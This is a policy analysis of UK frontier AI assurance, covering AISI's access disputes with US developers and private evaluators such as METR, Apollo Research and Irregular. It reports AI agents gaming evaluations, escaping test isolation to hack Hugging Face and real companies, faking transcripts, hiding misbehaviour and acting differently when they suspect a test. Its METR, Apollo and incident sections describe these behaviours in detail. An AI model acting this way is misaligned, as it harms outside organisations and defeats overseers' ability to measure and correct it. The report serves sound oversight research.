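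A supporter of private testing could accept most of this argument. The researchers expect auditors selected by the company to be lenient, because those auditors want to be hired again, and would use them only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. For critical audits, they consider both public bodies and specialists appointed by a public body suitable, and such a specialist could be a private firm. If the government appointed Irregular to test a model, cleared its staff and received the results directly, the arrangement would be consistent with the paper. It would be much harder to defend on the researchers' criteria if the developer chose Irregular, even to run the same test.

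The argument also assumes that a public body is independent of the developers it tests. AISI does not take developers' fees, but it belongs to the Cabinet Office, which also runs the government's AI strategy. A government trying to attract AI companies might prefer not to publish an embarrassing result about one of them. There is no public evidence that this has affected AISI's findings, and its results on cheating were unflattering to the developers. Still, private testers with different funders would make it harder for any one institution to hide a bad result.

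The case for testing by public bodies is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, where the information is most sensitive. It is weaker for hacking, where private firms already have much of the expertise and published results may help defenders. Stein and colleagues advise private testers to specialise in one or two subjects and to develop methods on open models first, which would suit a British firm that wanted to start with cyber security.

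### What AISI does not do

AISI's April evaluation had no pass mark. AISI reported how often Mythos Preview completed a particular attack and left Anthropic and the government to decide how to respond. AISI does not certify models as safe, so a company that builds a product on Mythos Preview cannot cite the evaluation as approval.

AISI does not set the rules either. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would instead work with developers on good practice that might later become formal standards. Private firms currently have no standard to be accredited against, but they would if these standards set out how to run a cyber range, how many attempts to make and what to report.

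AISI also publishes selectively. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it wrote its AISI Trends Report, but it has published detailed results that name the model for only some of them. It seems not to have published its February estimate that cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months until May, by which time two new models had outpaced it. The December results covered only OpenAI's models, and tests of other companies' models were still to come.

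AISI has good reason to withhold some of its findings. Details of a successful attack could help criminals, and developers might stop sharing unreleased models if AISI published everything it learned about them. But withholding findings makes it harder for people to choose between models. If AISI has published nothing about a model, a bank or hospital cannot tell whether AISI found nothing alarming, found something and told only the developer, or never tested it.

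## The White House request to withhold models from British testers

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and gave access to American testing organisations but not to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

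### From the June export controls to October

The US government had already temporarily banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. It imposed the ban after finding a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story. The ban covered foreign employees of American AI companies, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. By August the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access would affect Britain.

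On 9 September Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about Mythos 5.1 in the Commons. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Burnham replied only that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to reduce them. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said that AISI did not have the model and that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had it.

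De Zoete added that AISI could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is not very reassuring, because it is hard to know whether a model represents such a jump before testing it.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for "every new frontier model". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release weeks earlier, so either the US had already reviewed that model or the policy was newer than the official implied.

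Politico's sources were this official and one other person, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic in a month, but Mythos 5.1 is the only withheld model that anyone has named.

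The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Nobody has published the date of the request, and Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by then.

Narayan confirmed less than this in his statement on 12 October. He named only one new model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

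| Claim | Who reported it | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 | Financial Times | AISI's director confirmed it in writing |
| Anthropic did so because the US government asked | British officials who suspected it, and Politico by implication | Nothing. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access |
| The White House asked both companies to hold new models back | Politico | Unnamed American and British officials confirmed it, but no minister did |
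| AISI lost access to other new models | Some press reports | Nothing. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss |
| AISI regained access | The Telegraph | Narayan confirmed tests of the latest models, but named only Google's |

AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it later had access to a newer OpenAI model. The government does not appear to have said whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

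### Why AISI could not insist

AISI's access to models rests on voluntary agreements, so it would need an Act of Parliament to insist on seeing one. According to Westminster Brief, the agreements had worked well enough that a minister could say in May 2026 that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

MPs had worried about this arrangement two years earlier, in May 2024, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. But being named would put little pressure on a developer that is following its own government's wishes.

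The White House's request does not seem to have been a legal order either, but the June ban had shown that the US government could issue one. According to a Greek account of the Politico story, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the companies had to choose between refusing AISI and displeasing the White House. An American company with only a voluntary commitment to Britain would probably have found it easy to refuse AISI.

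### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to place legal requirements on these developers, but its list of planned bills did not include an AI bill.

DSIT repeated the intention in November 2024. The government was at one point drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. There was still no bill in December 2025, when a LabourList opinion piece, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), blamed "competing priorities".

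The government also had doubts about legislating. One of its witnesses told a UK Parliament committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where AI was going, and that the priority was to build expertise in AISI. This is a reasonable objection to writing technical tests into law, since AISI's own tests become outdated within months. It is a weaker objection to a law that entitles AISI to see a model, because such a law need not specify the tests.

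Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Five days later Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence.

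Burnham's proposals were mostly international. He was in New York for the UN General Assembly on 22 September, two days before the Politico story, and proposed a "single set of global principles and standards" with a leading role for AISI. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The reports of Burnham's visit do not mention a new British law.

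UK ministers could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes that experts also still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The lack of statutory powers for model access was among the ten gaps it identified. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee also wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and pause dangerous training.

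Burnham accepted some of the committee's principles on 30 November but did not announce the bill. He suggested to MPs that the independent experts who check developers could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, and 10 Downing Street offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

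The only bill in that announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would make essential services, data centres and managed IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours. It might help Britain respond to an attack by a frontier model, but the duties Downing Street described would not give anyone the right to test such a model. More than two years after the King's Speech, the government has not introduced binding requirements on frontier developers.

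### What a British assurance firm could expect

AISI had government backing, security-cleared staff and nearly three years of working with the developers. A private British firm would have a weaker case for access to an American model, and whether it kept that access would depend on the terms of the restriction.

The reported request was about AISI, so a private firm testing for OpenAI might have been unaffected. But the White House's reason, that American systems should be secure before partners got the models, would apply to a British firm too. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. A British assurer with a US subsidiary might have qualified, although Anthropic has not published how it chose them. The June ban applied by nationality, so British testers in an American office would have lost access along with everyone in London. To be safe from all three measures, a firm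 would need an American entity with American staff, which would make it hard to describe as a British assurer.

The firm could enforce a contract with the developer, but the developer's lawyers would probably include an exception for government restrictions.

Clients who need tests of unreleased models now have a reason to prefer American assurers, since some of them had access to Mythos 5.1 when AISI did not. This is awkward for MPs who hope that Britain will export AI assurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help create a domestic market, partly by defining requirements for "sovereign assurance" of AI in critical infrastructure. UKAS could then certify British firms that meet those requirements. Certification could help a firm gain credentials and customers, but it could not give the firm access to a model that an American company was withholding.

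The proposal works better for models already on sale in Britain. A power company that wants to know whether its AI agent obeys its limits can let an assurer test the agent through the company's own account. The assurer would have only black-box access with the safeguards on, which is often enough to check the agent's behaviour but not to find out the most the model can do. A model on sale can still become unavailable, as Anthropic's customers found in June, so the power company should ask what happens to its agent if the developer has to withdraw the model.

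### A legal right of access

If Parliament had passed a law in 2025 requiring developers to give AISI every model before selling it in Britain, the law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because nobody in Britain could buy it. Parliament could instead have covered every model made by a company that does business in Britain, including Anthropic. But obeying that law would have meant defying the White House, and breaking American law if the US government had extended its export controls. Anthropic might have preferred to pay a fine or leave the British market. The committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the US and China, outside the reach of British law.

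A legal right would be more useful in disputes that do not involve a foreign government. A developer may be in a hurry to release a model, or may not want to provide a version without safeguards. The threat of a fine could work in these cases, particularly for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Developers might then give AISI only what the law required, when they now volunteer more. The law could reduce this risk by listing the kinds of access that testers need.

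Private assurers would gain little from a right that belonged only to AISI. The committee's proposed regulator would matter more to them, because developers required to obtain independent verification would have to find a verifier and give it access. Illinois already requires audits, and Anthropic has drafted a US bill under which evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If American law reserved that role for American firms, British assurers would need a British law even more.

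### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is the best remedy when a US government decision is the obstacle, and it seems to have worked in October. Narayan attributed his confidence about future access to conversations with the Americans. Britain also has something to offer in return, because the US government could learn a lot from AISI's tests. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

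The weakness is that an administration can change its mind again. The governments have not published the terms of the October settlement, so it is unclear whether AISI now tests models alongside American reviewers or after them. If it tests after them, a four-week window before release and a three-week US review would leave AISI one week, but its standard round of manual testing takes one to two. Britain could then have pre-release access but too little time to use it.

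An agreement between governments would probably also leave out private firms, unless Britain negotiated access for contractors that AISI appointed. The G20 deal that Burnham wants is further away, since the leaders' summit is in November 2027. The Straits Times reports that he has acknowledged the world cannot wait that long.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Neither the White House nor a developer can stop a British tester from examining an open-weight model that the tester has already downloaded. These models would be worth testing even if no models were withheld. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects them to spread quickly because they are cheap and easy to adopt, and notes that they are difficult to control after release.

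Open models are a poor substitute for the newest closed ones. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can do doubles every 4.7 months. Open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, so at that rate the best open model can handle tasks only about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed model can. The real gap may be larger, because the newest models have improved faster than AISI estimated. A government that tested only open models would usually learn about a dangerous ability months after a closed model first had it.

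Practising on open models would also help a private assurer make better use of brief access to a closed one. A firm that had already built its cyber range and scoring software could spend a week of access testing the model rather than setting up.

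## What METR and Apollo Research found in OpenAI's models

Like Irregular, METR and Apollo Research are private organisations that have tested closed frontier models. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested an OpenAI model in June 2026 and investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents that August. Apollo Research, a London company that looks for deception in AI models, worked with OpenAI to study covert behaviour in 2025.

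### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. AISI's time horizons work the same way but use an 80% success rate. Task length is the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model can run, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

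The estimate comes from a curve fitted to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the model's chance of success is roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ), where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Suppose a model solves eight of ten one-hour tasks and two of ten 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of four hours. Suppose also that in four of its eight failures on the 16-hour tasks, the model cheated to get an answer that the scoring program accepted. If the tester counts those four as successes, the model has solved six of the ten 16-hour tasks and its horizon rises to about 50 hours. If the tester discards them, the model has solved two of six, which gives a horizon of about six hours.

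METR had to make the same choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) explains.

| How the tester treats cheating | Invented model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 4 hours | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | About 6 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | About 50 hours | Over 270 hours | None given |

### Why none of the three scores is reliable

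METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the figure of 11.3 hours. This is a reasonable way to score what the model did, but it may understate what the model could have done, since a model that cheated might also have been able to finish the task properly. Counting cheating as success may overstate what it could have done. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

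METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The method had worked better a few model generations earlier. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with eight times for GPT-5.6 Sol even under the standard scoring.

The problem would remain if a government body did the measuring, since AISI has had similar trouble with its own time horizons and with models that cheat. METR also thinks prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, so two firms' results could differ for that reason alone.

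METR nonetheless said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment may well be right, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

METR tested mainly for ability rather than alignment, but it noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents OpenAI reported to it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. This is fairly weak reassurance, since a developer that catches clumsy deception might still miss skilful deception. METR similarly noted that if future models misbehave much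 less, they may have learned to avoid detection. It added that a test before release cannot settle the matter, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal security tests got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what the agents were trying to do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked on the investigation as a METR contractor (Wijk et al., 2026).

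The investigators agreed the scope with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they had six days in total. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions. The transcripts included each agent's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

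If the investigators had stopped after two days instead of returning, they would have unknowingly based their account on a minority of the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were enough, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, covering every agent in the relevant tests that had used the board. The investigators estimated that these agents wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

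The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. Each agent had to break into a practice target using one specified weakness, and the benchmark's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They wrongly believed it would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer, so they searched for information about how it worked. This seems to have been the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face, ahead of stealing the answers.

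About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least 20% were interested in altering their own transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to deceive the scorer rather than a human.

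This is good evidence about the agents' aims, because the investigators could compare what hundreds of agents wrote privately with what they then did. But the investigators themselves read only a small part of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading at an ordinary speed would need roughly 100 hours to read two million. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and OpenAI provided the usage, worth about $400,000, for free.

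GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying to them, but they could not rule it out. A public investigator would have faced the same difficulty, but could have reduced it by checking the model's work with another developer's model, if OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to leave its systems.

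Other matters were beyond their reach:

- About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had since deactivated. The investigators could not give it new tasks to see how it would behave.
- They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign otherwise.
- At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. All were small and obvious tests, but more skilful fakes would be harder to find.
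- They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, how far the break-in went, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave these out.

The excluded questions are the most useful for preventing another incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months. Apollo Research argues that testing only a model's final version could not have caught the incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

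### Models that recognise a test

Apollo's 2025 study with OpenAI examined *covert actions*, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or hides relevant information from the people it works for. The researchers also tried to train this behaviour out of OpenAI's models. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, a problem that affects every alignment evaluation. In one training run, the rate of these remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

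*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and adapt its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers tested its effect by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and letting it continue from the edited version. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates probably differ because the researchers could remove remarks only from attempts that had them, and insert them only into attempts that did not.

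Suppose a model acts covertly in 24.2% of attempts when it does not suspect a test and in 13.2% when it does, and that it never suspects a test in ordinary use. If it is suspicious in 2% of test attempts, an assurer will measure a rate of 24.0%, close to the true rate in ordinary use. If it is suspicious in 20.6%, the assurer will measure 21.9%. At 80%, the measured rate falls to 15.4%, more than a third below the true rate. The 80% figure is plausible. The forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic saw remarks showing such suspicion rise from 20% to 80% on one set of tests while it was training Claude Sonnet 4.5.

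Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, partly explains why models reason about being tested. OpenAI found that this reasoning increased in o3 and newer models during training aimed at improving their abilities. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that researchers in the joint study removed every example that mentioned being tested from an early stage of the anti-deception training, but such remarks still became more common as training went on. He expects the same to happen at any developer that trains models this way.

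Counting the remarks can miss cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for written remarks. A tester who could see only the written reasoning would have missed most of this awareness.

However, the evidence that awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that editing open-weight models' reasoning had little effect on their answers in one experiment. In another, awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that just learning about evaluations during training can make models behave more safely in tests, even if they never mention evaluations.

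*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, illustrates the uncertainty. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, 24% of its attempts were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other attempts. This is only a correlation, and the danger may have been easiest to see in the tasks that made the model suspicious. In one attempt, the model wrote that it was probably in a test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

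Apollo argues that evaluators must assume models are always aware of being evaluated and that this awareness always has a material effect on black-box tests. The published evidence does not show this for every model, and Apollo benefits from demand for more intensive testing. The assumption is still a sensible precaution when a wrong verdict would be dangerous, because a tester with only black-box access cannot tell whether awareness is affecting a given model's results.

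Evaluation awareness mainly weakens clean results, which assurance firms' customers usually want. A covert action during a test is still definite evidence, and the true rate of covert actions may be higher than the measured rate.

### What OpenAI provided and controlled

| | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | The Hugging Face investigation | Apollo's study of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire | Message records, about 1,300 transcripts, interviews | The ability to edit the model's reasoning |
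| Expertise | Building and scoring long software tasks, spotting cheating | Tracing events through huge records, checking an AI's analysis | Designing tests for deception, experimenting on a model's reasoning |
| Payment | METR's policy is to take none | None, but free use of GPT-5.6 Sol | Not published, though Apollo normally charges |
| Control over publication | OpenAI had to review and approve the report | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Not published |

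METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the June report for confidential information but would not judge its conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

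The August terms were slightly better in one respect, because the investigators could publish a summary statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. One commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that America's transport safety investigators have.

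METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to test the next model. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for fair market value, does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but the norms do not address who chooses the evaluator or whether a client can stop Apollo from publishing.

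### The expertise an evaluator needs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, distinguishes three uses of an outside assessor. An assessor can confirm the developer's own work, test the model with different methods, or add skills and staff that the developer lacks.

Confirming a developer's work requires less access, because the assessor may need only documents. The assessor must still understand both evaluation methods and the danger in question. For example, a reviewer of a biological weapons test has to judge whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Repeating the tests also requires an understanding of how AI models work and strong statistical skills. Reviewing a developer's whole safety argument requires experience with such arguments and enough independence to challenge their assumptions.

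This could be a realistic first step for British firms that already audit management systems, if they hired specialists. METR has done a version of it by reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

The Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that there are no technical standards for frontier capability tests. Developers have an interest in saying so, because a shortage gives them a reason not to hire an assessor. The shortage can also excuse them from independent evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires these of signatories only if they can find qualified assessors. A larger supply of assessors would make that excuse harder to use.

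Evaluators are expensive to hire. Apollo Research's London job advertisement for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* offers between £100,000 and £200,000 a year. A team of ten at those rates would cost between £1 million and £2 million in salaries alone, roughly a quarter to a half of the average British specialist assurance firm's annual value added. An ordinary firm could afford such a team only if it already had customers for its work.

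### Who could do this in Britain

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that probably only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on testing frontier models for safety at specialised non-profits and government institutes. They count 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo, so both are much smaller than AISI. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo, which would benefit from the larger auditing industry it proposes, but that gives them no obvious reason to understate their size.

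Apollo is the clearest British example of a private organisation that already does this work. Its staff test major developers' models every couple of weeks, according to the recruitment notice *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*. *About Apollo* says the organisation evaluated models for "all major labs" in 2025. In September 2026, Apollo also tested the system that OpenAI uses to review its coding agents' actions, and reported vulnerabilities that the two companies are working to fix.

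Apollo began in 2023 as a non-profit project, funded partly by a grant (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but has a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that a non-profit would struggle to meet growing demand. It raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y, and philanthropy still pays for some of its research. One of its three board seats is for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission first.

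The public benefit corporation is an American legal form, so Apollo may legally be an American company even though it developed in London. It has also opened an office in San Francisco. These American ties could protect it from some of the restrictions that made AISI lose access to Mythos 5.1, but the British government could not rely on it as a domestic supplier the way it can rely on AISI.

Apollo also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents, to companies that build or use them. It has more reason than METR to behave like an ordinary member of the assurance market. In November 2025 it was working towards its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

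It is harder to judge what other British candidates could do. Faculty, a London company, both tests models and builds AI systems for clients, so it would have a sharper conflict of interest than assurers usually have if it tested a model that its own products used. Advai, which took part in Singapore's pilot, has experience attacking AI products, which is useful preparation for testing the underlying models. Britain's penetration testers, who break into clients' systems to find weaknesses, have some of the skills needed for cyber evaluations. Brundage and colleagues describe penetration testing as a mature industry, but consider testing for weaknesses specific to AI systems far less developed. Testing for deception is even further from what most security firms do.

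Apollo's 15 to 20 people equal 0.12% to 0.16% of the 12,572 that DSIT's survey counted in the British assurance market in 2024. Ten organisations of that size would still make up less than 2%. The survey may not have counted Apollo, because it left out charities and research organisations and Apollo was still a non-profit project at the time. Apollo's staff has probably grown since January, though some of the new jobs are in San Francisco.

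## Outsourced security tests that reached real companies

A firm that tests whether a model can break into computers also has to keep the model away from computers outside the test. Irregular, the private firm that tested GPT-6 Astra, failed to do this in 2026, and models from four developers got into real organisations' systems. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular as Pattern Labs in 2023, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

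### What went wrong in Irregular's tests

Irregular was running capture-the-flag exercises for the developers. In the one that caused most of the trouble, the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the instructions gave the model the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where it would find the target. But the name also belonged to a real website, and the test machines were connected to the internet. The model stayed inside the simulation in most runs, but attacked the real company in a handful.

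Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed account of such incidents by a developer. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three exercises, in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. In the case of the shared name, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before it was taken down. An unreleased research model got into a third company.

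The research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised this in all four of its runs, but carried on. Anthropic suggested that newer models may respond better, but accepted that three uncontrolled incidents are not enough to show this.

| Developer | What its models got into | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | Its own review, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
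| OpenAI | One real website | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One organisation | Irregular told it in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

Nobody noticed these incidents for weeks, and in Anthropic's case for about three months. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic, the client, discovered the mistake by its tester, Irregular, and told Irregular on 27 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either.

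The table adds up to eight organisations, but some are probably duplicates. OpenAI (2026) and Google also described a fictional company that shared a real one's name. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed. The true number could be from three to eight, and Irregular has not published a total.

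### Who was responsible

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's version is more informative. Anthropic told Claude in a prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular supplied machines that were connected, and apparently neither company checked the prompt against the machines before the tests began. Irregular also considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests, so its staff might not have been surprised to find the machines connected.

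Irregular promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. The rest of its account is harder to rely on. It attributed the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic had described three. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told *The Record* that Irregular had variously explained the shared name as a human mistake, the result of a website too obscure to find, and the risk that somebody registers a matching name after the test is designed. He complained that outside readers could not check any of it (The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

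Irregular's clients also affected when it could speak. Irregular said in August that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google, which already knew, had not. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped by itself each time. That is a reason to worry less about Gemini, but it does little to justify keeping quiet about a faulty test environment that other developers were using.

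Google notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

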